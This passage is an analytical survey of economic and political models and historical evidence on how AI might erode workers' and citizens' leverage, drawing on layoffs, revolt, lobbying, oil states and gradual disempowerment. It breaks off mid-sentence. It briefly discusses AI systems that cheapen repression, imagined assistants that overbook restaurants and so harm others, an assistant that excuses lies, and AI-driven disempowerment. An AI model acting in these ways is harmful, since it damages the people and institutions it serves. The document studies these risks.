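Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to compare policies. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, which is 15.2 here, charges the firm for the losses it causes its rivals and turns its gain of 9.2 into a loss of 6. A basic income that pays everyone the same amount raises every firm's sales but does not change the gain of 9.2. A tax on profits also fails, because it reduces the profits from automating and from not automating by the same proportion. Retraining helps by raising η. Better AI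 makes the problem worse if it produces more per task than a person does, because each firm then also hopes to win customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all the firms automate.

The model explains how firms can unintentionally harm workers and owners, but it leaves out bargaining leverage. The workers are not players in the game; they take the going wage, and they cut their spending when they lose their jobs. In one extension, wages fall as automation spreads, but the fall comes from an assumed link between layoffs and wages rather than from bargaining.

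The trap also depends on automation reducing the owners' joint profit. Suppose displaced workers recovered 60 per cent of their wages instead of 20 per cent. Lost sales would fall to 8 per job, the industry would gain 2 from each cut, and full automation would maximise joint profit. Each displaced worker would still lose 16. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a planner who cares about workers' income as well as profits, and who would therefore want less automation. But the modeller has to choose how much weight the planner gives to workers' income.

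The result assumes that lost wages leave the industry. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the AI supplier spends none of the 30 it receives on them either. Some spending by owners would shrink the loss, but in the example they would have to spend 1.6 times what they saved to remove it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. This is not certain, since owners and AI suppliers also spend money in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new work quickly. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the effect, because a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits.

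### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, asked why the rich in northern Europe permanently gave the poor the vote, while in much of Latin America they repeatedly took it back. In their model, the political system can change through conflict between a rich elite and a poor majority. While the elite rule, they set taxes and the poor can revolt. The elite can respond to this threat by redistributing money or extending the vote. In a democracy, the poor set taxes and the elite can attempt a coup.

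Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the condition for a credible threat in its simplest form. Let θ be the elite's share of national income and μ the share of output that a revolt would destroy for good. Without redistribution the poor receive 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds in this model, and afterwards the poor receive everything that remains, 1 − μ. They prefer to revolt when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which is the same as

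θ > μ.

Suppose national income is 100, the elite take 60 and a revolt would destroy 50. The poor have 40 and would have 50 after a revolt, so the elite must offer them something. Now suppose AI raises the elite's share to 75 and the damage from a revolt to 80. The poor have 25 and would have only 20 after a revolt. Although inequality has risen, the threat of revolt has disappeared, so the elite can keep power without sharing income, extending the vote or even repressing anyone.

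The 2001 paper uses the same logic, but the destruction lasts only one period, and recessions are the dangerous times because people have less to lose.

The model also explains why an elite might give up power instead of just paying. In the case where the elite take 60 and a revolt would destroy 50, the poor would gain 10 a year by revolting. If they had the vote, they would choose taxes that bring them an extra 15 a year. The elite could promise to pay the same amount without giving up power, but if the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten, the elite will pay only in those years. If people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, that promise is worth less than 3 a year to someone deciding whether to revolt now, so it would not prevent a revolt. Giving the poor the vote would prevent one, because the elite could not later take back the 15 a year.

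Acemoglu then lets the elite pay a share of their income to make revolt impossible for a time. If repression is cheap enough, the elite choose it over sharing income or power. Higher inequality makes them more willing to repress, because the poor would vote for higher taxes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to expect AI to lower the cost of repression. Governments have depended on soldiers and police, so they could not antagonise them too much. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that constraint, and advanced systems might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the state. In Acemoglu's model, a government would then repress in cases where it would once have made concessions.

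AI's effect on μ is less clear. A revolt might destroy more if production came to depend on data centres and models that their owners could switch off, or less if the machines kept running after the owners had fled. μ matters in the model, but whether AI would raise or lower it still has to be established.

Another important assumption is that the poor act as one. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by assuming that those who take part in a revolt receive private rewards, so nobody gains by leaving the risk to others. In the lectures, whether citizens can organise in a given year is random. Neither version explains how people come to act together, which is probably what better surveillance would affect most. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether threats of revolt actually led to wider voting rights.

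### Limits that citizens enforce together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studies the step that Acemoglu and Robinson take for granted. He models political officials and the citizens whose rights they might violate. He treats defending those rights as a coordination problem among citizens, whose differences make it hard to solve without some central guide. Limits on government last only if respecting them is in officials' own interest.

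Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a ruler can take 3 from either the farmers or the townspeople. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both groups resist. If the ruler targets the farmers, they would rather resist and lose 1 than lose 3, if the townspeople joined them. But the townspeople would lose 1 and gain nothing. If this happens only once, the townspeople don't resist, so the farmers don't either, and the ruler takes the 3.

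The result can change if the groups expect to face the ruler every year. Suppose each helps the other when the ruler attacks, and both know that if either fails to help, nobody will resist again and the ruler will take 3 from each group every year. The townspeople then compare a cost of 1 now with a loss of 3 in every later year. If they value each year at β times the year before, they resist when

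1 < 3β / (1 − β),

which holds whenever β is above one quarter. A ruler who expects this leaves the farmers alone, and nobody has to pay for resistance. Yet the pattern in which nobody helps anybody is also an equilibrium, with the same people and the same payoffs.

The better pattern lasts only if the groups agree on what counts as a violation. Suppose a ministry replaces its benefits officers with a program that rejects more claims in the countryside. The farmers may see this as an abuse while the townspeople see a more efficient office, and then the two groups will not resist together. A constitution can help by setting limits that everyone knows, and knows that others know.

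Dragu and Polborn apply this idea to administrators whom a government asks to carry out unlawful orders. If the officials all know the gist of human rights laws, each can better predict whether colleagues will also refuse. That check would weaken if AI systems carried out the orders, unless their developers had built them to refuse.

Of the five models, Weingast's comes closest to describing legitimacy. It adds to the earlier example of neighbours who accept or defy a court by explaining why people might defend rights that are not their own. It also shows how disagreement about what counts as an abuse by officials could end that protection even if nobody's interests had changed. But the model takes agreement about abuses as given. If AI makes official decisions harder to understand, people may stop agreeing on which ones are abuses, and the model does not explain how they would reach agreement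 again. Legitimacy also includes accepting lawful decisions one dislikes, which the model does not cover because its citizens are guarding against officials who overstep.

### Values that parents and society pass on

In a model with endogenous preferences, the process being modelled changes what people want. According to Bisin and Verdier (2023), economists have worked intensively on such models for two decades, drawing on evolutionary biology and anthropology from the 1980s.

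*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models parents as the players and lets the mix of values in the population change. Parents care about their children but judge a child's life by their own values, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. As Pichler describes the approach, parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their values, and this effort sets the probability that the child adopts them directly. Children who don't adopt their parents' values directly pick up values from society at large.

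Suppose a share q of parents are strict about honesty and the rest are lenient. Effort d succeeds with probability d, and a child whose parents fail copies a random adult. Strict parents gain from success only if the child would otherwise have become lenient, which happens with probability 1 − q. They therefore try harder when strict people are rare. If success is worth 1 to either kind of parent and effort costs d²/2, strict parents choose d = 1 − q and lenient parents choose d = q. The next generation's share of strict people is

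q + q(1 − q)(d_strict − d_lenient).

If 30 per cent of the population is strict now, strict parents make an effort of 0.7 and lenient parents 0.3, so the strict share rises to 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.4 = 38.4 per cent. It keeps rising until it reaches half, where both groups try equally hard. The population's values shift because of what parents want and how burdensome they find the effort, without anyone choosing the result.

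Suppose an AI assistant that always excuses lies is added to the example, and half of the children who would have copied a random adult now copy it instead. If parents notice, strict parents try harder and lenient parents relax. In the long run the population stays evenly split, but strict parents make three times as much effort as lenient ones (0.75 against 0.25). If parents do not notice, and choose their effort as though those children still copied random adults, the strict share falls to about 29 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the invented cost of effort, but an equally biased assistant can cause drift in one society and not in another, depending on whether parents notice. The game does not determine whether they will.

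The survival of both values also depends on imperfect empathy. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, instead assumed perfect empathy, where parents judge a child's life as the child would. In their model, one value takes over the whole population, and history and expectations together determine which one. A shorter 2001 paper by Bisin and Verdier had also linked perfect empathy to populations that converge on a single set of preferences. A forecast of drift could therefore depend heavily on a small difference in how parents care about their children.

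Only values the modeller listed in advance can appear in the model, and adults in the model never change their values. AI assistants talk to adults every day, so values might drift within a single generation. The model also doesn't specify whether a shift in values is harmful.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) models a faster change, in which elites pay to alter what the public wants. An elite needs majority support but is unsure what it will need that support for. A public split near the middle is useful because the elite can win a majority for either side by persuading only a few people. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite moves society towards this division more quickly. With two competing elites, division could increase or decrease, because each may prefer a united public that its rival would find hard to win over. The prediction is theoretical and concerns deliberate manipulation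 more than drift, since the elites intend the change and their own aims stay fixed.

### Lobbying for policies and for power

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, built the standard model of lobbying to explain why governments protect some industries from foreign competition. The players are a government and a set of organised interest groups. Each group offers the government a schedule of payments, with a sum for every policy it might adopt. The government then picks the policy that maximises

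C + aW,

where C is the money it receives, W is the total welfare of the population, and a is the weight it gives to welfare. In equilibrium it acts as if a gain to someone in an organised group counted 1 + a and the same gain to anyone else counted only a.

Suppose the supplier of hospital AI from the earlier example gains 12 from its exemption, while patients lose 20. The exemption lowers total welfare by 8. If a is 1, a payment just above 8 persuades the government, and the supplier keeps almost 4. If a is 2, the supplier would have to pay more than 16, which exceeds its gain of 12. If the patients had their own organisation, they could outbid the supplier even when a is 1.

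This model explains how policy can favour a small group even though the government cares about everyone. But it treats as fixed which groups are organised, how much the government cares about welfare, and which policies are available. In the model, getting the exemption changes none of these, so next year's game is the same as this year's. This leaves out how one favourable law makes the next one easier to get. Also, the supplier in the earlier example offered an expert, and the committee may not have known it was giving anything up.

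Acemoglu presents a model, based on his 2008 paper with Robinson, in which two groups compete for control of the political system. A few landowning families spend money to increase their group's power. The citizens' power comes from their numbers and varies with luck, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. Whichever side is stronger chooses this year's labour laws and decides whether next year's system will be democratic. The landowners want laws that hold wages down, because lower wages raise the rent on their land.

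Suppose there are ten families, one unit of money buys one unit of power, and democracy gives the citizens 20 extra units of power. In a democracy each family spends 2 more, which cancels the citizens' bonus. Winning is worth the same and power costs the same under both systems, so the families keep buying power until they are as likely to win as they were before democracy. The citizens don't respond in kind because there are so many of them that each leaves the spending to others.

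This result depends on money buying as much power in a democracy as it does under the other system. If the families' spending is less effective in a democracy, they win less often there, and the country moves back and forth between the two systems. The families are more likely to win when winning is worth more, when there are fewer of them, and when money buys more power.

An industry with a few large AI firms and much at stake in regulation would meet the conditions for heavy spending on influence. It is less clear whether AI would make influence cheaper for firms than for everyone else. A system that drafts a company's submission to a regulator can also draft one for a patients' group, though the company may have better data and more staff to follow up. The model can be used to work out what follows in each case, but the modeller has to assume a price of power.

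### Selection among firms and AI systems

All of these models have players who pursue goals, but in an evolutionary model a habit can spread simply because those who have it grow faster or get copied more often. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies this approach to firms that employ both people and AI agents, using multi-level selection, the idea that selection can act on individuals and groups at the same time.

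Suppose two firms each run 100 AI agents, some of which check their work carefully. Careful agents finish fewer jobs, so each firm makes fewer copies of them. But customers prefer the firm with more careful agents, so that firm grows.

| | Careful agents before | Careful agents after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Firm B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Both firms | 100 of 200 (50%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

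Carefulness declines inside each firm and still becomes more common overall. The Price equation, which Harré takes from evolutionary biology, separates the two effects. When the total number of agents stays the same, as it does here, the equation is

change in average = Cov(growth of firm, carefulness of firm) + average of Cov(growth of agent, carefulness of agent) within firms.

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise together. In the example, competition between firms adds 6 percentage points and competition within them subtracts 4, leaving the rise of 2. If customers could not tell careful firms from careless ones, the 6 points would disappear and carefulness would decline.

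Harré splits the effect inside firms into separate terms for people, AI agents, and the influence of each on the other. He treats institutional rules as ways to change the balance, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. This approach suits structural risk because the set of players changes as firms and agents multiply or disappear, and nobody has to intend the overall result.

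However, the equation is an accounting identity. Harré stresses that it uses only covariances and is not causal. It can separate the effects once someone has measured how fast each firm and agent grew, but it doesn't show why customers reward careful firms or whether they will keep doing so. If firms that rely less on people grow faster, the same equation will describe the displacement of people equally well.

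### AI systems designed for a fixed world

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026; four of the five contributors are affiliated with Google DeepMind) object that developers also build AI around fixed models. In a standard mathematical description of an AI agent's task, the probability that an action leads to a given situation and the reward it earns don't depend on how the agent generally behaves. Once the agent is in use, though, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, so the conditions it faces are no longer those it was trained for.

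In one imagined example, set on an evening in San Francisco in 2027, competing AI assistants make extra restaurant bookings to be sure of a table for their users. Restaurants overbook in response, and pricing programs react to demand that isn't real. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although each system did its own job well. In another example, young radiologists learn from AI annotations while older ones lose practice. Doctors then confirm what the AI suggests, and the AI learns from their confirmations.

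Trivedi and colleagues call the approach self-undermining, because exploiting past patterns harder gives others more reason to change them. This is convincing for the restaurants, where everyone reacts strategically, but less so for the radiologists, who lose skill through lack of practice. Their adaptation makes the AI look more reliable, so the system may get no signal to stop.

Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI against opponents that adapt, treating institutions as part of the design, and preserving people's ability to act. Their mathematical framework is a Markov game, in which the situation changes from round to round depending on what all the players do. Such a game could show the decline in the radiologists' skill if that skill were included as part of the situation. But the modeller still has to specify the players and what each one wants. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation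 as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. If AI also changes what people consider good, deciding which equilibria are good requires a standard that the game does not provide.

### Which models answer the objection

Bisin and Verdier show that games can let preferences change. In their model, values change as a result of parents' choices, and the direction can be surprising. They do not address whether this drift is harmful.

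Games need not hold the rules fixed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's models, the players decide who will set taxes or write the labour laws in later years. The models deal less well with changes in power, because the modeller supplies the numbers for the damage a revolt would do, the cost of repression and the price of influence. AI would affect politics largely by changing those numbers.

Weingast explains how a shared standard can restrain officials, but he assumes the hardest part of legitimacy, which is that citizens share one. Grossman and Helpman likewise assume the hardest part of capture, since they begin with some groups already organised and others not. *The AI Layoff Trap* does derive an unintended loss from ordinary competition, but it leaves out bargaining leverage. In its model, the trap disappears once the owners stop losing, regardless of what happens to the workers.

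Joining the models together would close some of these gaps, because one model can sometimes explain what another assumes. Acemoglu and Robinson take the elite's share of income as given, but layoffs raise it. Groups can lobby over the automation tax that would end the layoffs. In the example with 20 firms, the industry gains 6 for every job the tax saves, so it should support the tax if the government returns the revenue. The AI suppliers lose a sale worth 30 for each job saved, so they should oppose it. If the suppliers win, more layoffs follow, and workers have less money to organise with before the next vote. The algebra becomes hard to manage after a few rounds, so researchers who want to follow such loops further generally use simulation.

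## Historical evidence on whether institutions serve people because they need them

In several of the formal models, what rulers and employers will concede depends on what they would lose without ordinary people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and three others, builds a theory of AI risk on that dependence. It makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
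2. People keep these systems in line through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit alignment, which means that institutions serve people because they need their work and cooperation.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
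6. If enough of them drift together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate implicit alignment. A shopper can buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay because somebody needs her work too. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its output for over a century. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideologies have also depended on people, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that could sustain an ideology without human followers would remove that limit.

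If the fifth claim is true, the process is hard to stop. Firms that replace workers can spend the extra profit on lobbying and advertising for further replacement, much as tobacco companies influenced laws and public attitudes for decades. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. In a mild outcome, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In a severe one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

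In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make the narrower argument that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten an organisation's hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar collapse of democratic institutions but treats it as a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but very severe.

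These arguments depend on the historical claim that institutions have served people largely because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect of this need is hard to see, since nobody has observed a society without it. But the need for ordinary people has risen and fallen, so one can check whether institutions treated them better when they needed them more. Two kinds of case would count against the claim. An institution might badly need people and still treat them badly, which would show that need is not enough to secure good treatment. Or it might treat people well though it hardly needs them, which would show that something else can secure it. The second kind matters more for AI, because AI would reduce the need for people.

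### Governments that live off oil

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government draws much of its income from a source such as oil. Such a government needs its citizens less than one that depends on their taxes. Drago and Laine think that AGI is more like oil than like the steam engine, because developing it takes immense capital, a few companies and states will control it, and its owners can earn money without employing many people. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

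Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the political effect of oil on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated the equation

democracy = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(minerals) + b₃(log of income per head) + b₄(Muslim share of population) + b₅(OECD membership) + b₆(earlier democracy) + year effects.

Oil here means exports of oil, gas and coal as a percentage of national output. Ross measured the explanatory factors five years before the democracy score, and he included the earlier score so that the equation would measure change over those five years. His estimate of b₁ was −0.035, so a state as dependent on fuel exports as Nigeria or Kuwait, at about 45 per cent of output, would lose about 1.5 points. Oil lowered the score more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score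 by 0.93 points if income per head was $800 beforehand, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Two more of Ross's tests bear on implicit alignment. Exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people and bring governments less money directly, did not reduce democracy. And when he added the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. This fits the idea that untaxed citizens make fewer demands, but leaves most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He quotes a Middle East specialist, John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxation in the region had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

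Ross's results come largely from comparing different countries, and oil states differ from others in many ways. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. A fixed-effects analysis removes such lasting differences by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he ran one, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

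In *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) focused on comparisons within countries and found that dependence on oil or minerals neither undermined democracy nor held back transitions to it. The version they published in 2011 used data from 1800 to 2006. They examined 53 resource-dependent countries individually, and democracy fell as resource income rose in only eight of them. It rose with resource income in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

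Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that this method had no control group. Suppose oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a hundred-point scale of democracy while other states rise from 20 to 60. Someone who looks only at the oil states will see progress and conclude that oil did no harm. In the real data, countries without much oil became democratic after 1980 at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per head counted as producers.

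Andersen and Ross also objected to treating two centuries as one period. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil as late as 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept better contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profit rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's equations, including the fixed effects, and found that oil held democracy back from about 1980 but not before. Lall reanalysed the data in 2017 with a statistical method for filling in missing values and came to the same conclusion.

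This version of the resource curse supports implicit alignment better than Ross's original study did. Many of the oil fields existed before 1970, but governments only later became able to fund themselves from them. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because they lack reliable records of when it happened in each country. The effect is also modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether the change is dated to 1980 or 1984.

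Andersen and Ross also cite studies finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but on average does not weaken democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception but doubt that many countries could copy it. Still, a rich democracy that began to live off AI profits would start out more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

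Dictatorships also vary in how well they serve their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per head, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of the Gulf, especially Oman's, to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler can later withdraw concessions. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect AI to make revolts easier to suppress.

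### Scarce workers after the Black Death

The Black Death made workers more necessary to landlords by killing perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. The English Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but wages rose anyway. Serfdom, under which peasants could not leave a lord's estate and owed him labour, had mostly died out in England by 1500. But east of the river Elbe, in Prussia, Poland and elsewhere, lords tightened serfdom over the following two centuries, restricting peasants' movement and demanding more days of unpaid work.

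In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner used the contrast between western and eastern Europe to argue against the view that population explained whether serfdom survived. When labour is scarce, workers can bargain for more, but lords also have a stronger motive to use force because runaways are harder to replace. Brenner argued that the outcome depended on which class was better organised. Western villagers had long resisted their lords together, while lords had directed the settlement of many eastern villages and left them with weaker institutions of their own.

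His critics started a debate that historians still call by his name. Heide Wunder disputed his picture of weak villages in eastern Germany. Others gave more weight to the growing market for grain in western Europe, which made forced labour more profitable. Most of the tightening came a century or more after the plague. The plague may also have been milder in parts of the east. Adam Izdebski and colleagues (2022) used ancient pollen to trace how much land people farmed, and found no sign that farming collapsed in Poland. The east may therefore not have faced the same shortage of workers as the west.

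Even with those doubts, the eastern serfs show that an institution can need people without serving them. Better options elsewhere did not help peasants whom the law forbade to leave. American slavery is an even clearer case, because planters depended almost entirely on the people they enslaved. People have bargaining leverage only if they are free to leave or organised enough to refuse together. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that institutions will serve people worse once they stop needing them. But people could therefore lose leverage through surveillance or restrictive contracts well before AI could do their work.

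### Output and wages in industrial Britain

British factory owners needed workers throughout the Industrial Revolution, but for about sixty years wages rose much more slowly than output. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Pay fell by almost a quarter relative to output. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent. Gregory Clark used different price data and found that wages started to grow earlier, so how long they lagged behind output is disputed.

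Allen explains why wages lagged and why they later caught up without reference to politics. New machinery made capital more valuable, so profits took a larger share of income. Industrialists saved and reinvested much of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for rising productivity to raise wages. The timing gives some support to implicit alignment. Wages began to catch up before 1867, when Parliament first gave the vote to large numbers of urban working men, so employers' demand for labour brought workers some of the gains they could not yet win by voting.

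In Allen's account, though, wages recovered because the new capital needed people to operate it. An owner who bought another hundred looms had to hire weavers to run them. If an owner's next investment is a hundred more AI agents that need no supervision, the same saving and investing could continue for decades without raising wages. The British case therefore gives little reason to expect wages to recover if AI replaces most labour. It gives more reason if AI still needs people to work alongside it, but even then the recovery could take sixty years, which is longer than a working life.

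### Mass armies, taxes and votes

Governments have also needed ordinary people as soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that extending the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich, but that fighting a war with a mass army raised them a great deal. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

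Scheve and Stasavage explain this by an argument about fairness that spread during the world wars. People argued that if the state conscripted the labour of the poor, it should also conscript the wealth of the rich. So the state's need for soldiers had its effect through a shared belief about equal sacrifice. A government can also conscript people and give them little in return. Prussia had compulsory military service from 1814, yet until 1918 it elected its parliament under a system that gave rich taxpayers' votes many times the weight of poor taxpayers' votes. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a mass war, but New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without such a war.

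The need for mass armies later declined. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) traced the size of the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways had made huge armies possible, and precise long-range weapons then made them less useful. This may be the closest precedent for a technology that lets states do without ordinary people in an essential role. Top tax rates have fallen in many rich countries since the 1970s, which fits the theory, though governments had other reasons to cut them. No established democracy took the vote away from men because it had stopped conscripting them, but those states still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

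### From less need to almost none

The institutions in every case so far still needed people. Oil states need engineers, police and soldiers, and the planters and factory owners needed nearly everyone they could get. History therefore contains many partial reductions in the need for people but no complete one. Suppose a government spends slightly less on schools each time its dependence on citizens' taxes falls by a tenth, from full dependence down to half. We cannot safely assume that this trend would continue until dependence reached zero. Spending might level off because voters defend it, or collapse once the government can also replace its police.

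Past reductions in the need for people also happened while most other institutions still needed them. An oil state sells to countries full of paying consumers, and its citizens can sometimes emigrate to a country that wants their labour. AI could reduce the need for people nearly everywhere at once. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs people to guard its rulers, whereas AI might replace the guards as well as the taxpayers. These differences suggest that the danger from AI may be greater than the history of oil states indicates.

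Other evidence suggests that Kulveit and colleagues may overstate how far institutions serve people because they need them. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in their governments' budgets. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to grow old. This is the best everyday evidence that explicit control, such as voting, can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a state whose institutions depend on everyone else, so their votes count for more than they would if nobody worked. No past case shows which explanation is right, because no democracy has ever run without workers.

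People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is weak protection when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to manufacturers. But the aristocrats remained rich for a long time, which is a milder outcome than the one in the sixth claim.

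There have been only one Black Death, one first industrial revolution and two world wars, so nobody can calculate the probability that institutions would abandon people they did not need. Comparing historical cases is more useful for finding the conditions that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Norway had working democratic institutions before its oil money arrived, and English peasants could already move or resist, so in both cases the protection was in place before people needed it.

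### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that theories of gradual decline leave out how people respond to it. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described AI harms that accumulate until society collapses. He says that all the feedback in their scenarios is reinforcing, so each loss causes further losses. In his view, real societies also have balancing feedback, in which a change provokes more opposition as it goes further.

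Such opposition arises partly because people act on what they think is happening. A rumour that a bank will fail, for example, can lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Similarly, the political effect of a layoff may depend less on whether AI caused it than on whom the public blames. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers may soften the shock, for example, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off an upheaval large enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity". In that case, predicting disempowerment might prevent it.

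Jedlička's examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. The government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

The Swing Riots may have had a larger indirect effect. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared the locations of the riots with the results of the 1831 election. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform, which helped pass the Reform Act of 1832. This is some of the best evidence that a threat of revolt can extend the vote, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. But the Act mainly enfranchised the middle class, and most farm labourers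 did not get the vote until 1884.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about unions, parties and organised conflict, but he goes too far in saying that they consider only reinforcing feedback. They discuss the hope that states, markets and culture will check one another, and they recommend measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They argue that these checks can fail, for instance when redistribution makes citizens dependent on the state.

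Their paper came out before his critique but contains the material for a good reply. Much of the resistance that Jedlička describes works only while somebody needs the people who resist. He cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. They won limits on its use because the studios could not make new shows without scripts. A strike by people whom software has already replaced would cost their former employer nothing. Similarly, soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can protect it only if the state has no other way to clear the street. Such balancing feedback is part of implicit alignment and would weaken with it.

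The reply does not cover voting, lawsuits or public opinion, which depend less directly on people's labour. It also assumes that automated security forces would work well enough to stop a revolt, which Kulveit and colleagues consider plausible but do not demonstrate. Jedlička concedes that decline could continue gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that societies that escaped earlier dangers may simply have been lucky. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need the people who resist, but many of those people may not feel the harm until later. Measuring how much leverage workers have already lost would require data on wages and employment.

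## Labour-market data on workers' bargaining leverage

Employment figures, the most familiar evidence on how AI affects workers, are a poor measure of leverage. In the earlier bargaining example, the worker kept the job but lost 20 of 45 units of income, and British factories kept hiring during the sixty years when pay lagged behind output. Leverage can also grow while jobs disappear. Container ships greatly reduced the number of dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States, but the remaining workers can halt much of the country's trade with Asia, and they earn more than most other manual workers.

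No statistical office records what each side would lose if the other walked away, so researchers infer leverage from pay, job changes and disputes.

### What the measures assume

Labour's share of income is the part of a firm's or a country's income that goes to workers. Suppose that 1 per cent more labour would raise a firm's output by θ per cent, and that the firm sells its product for μ times the cost of making one more unit. Suppose also that an extra worker brings in a fraction m more than the wage, so that m is 0.1 if the worker brings in $33 an hour and earns $30. Labour's share is then

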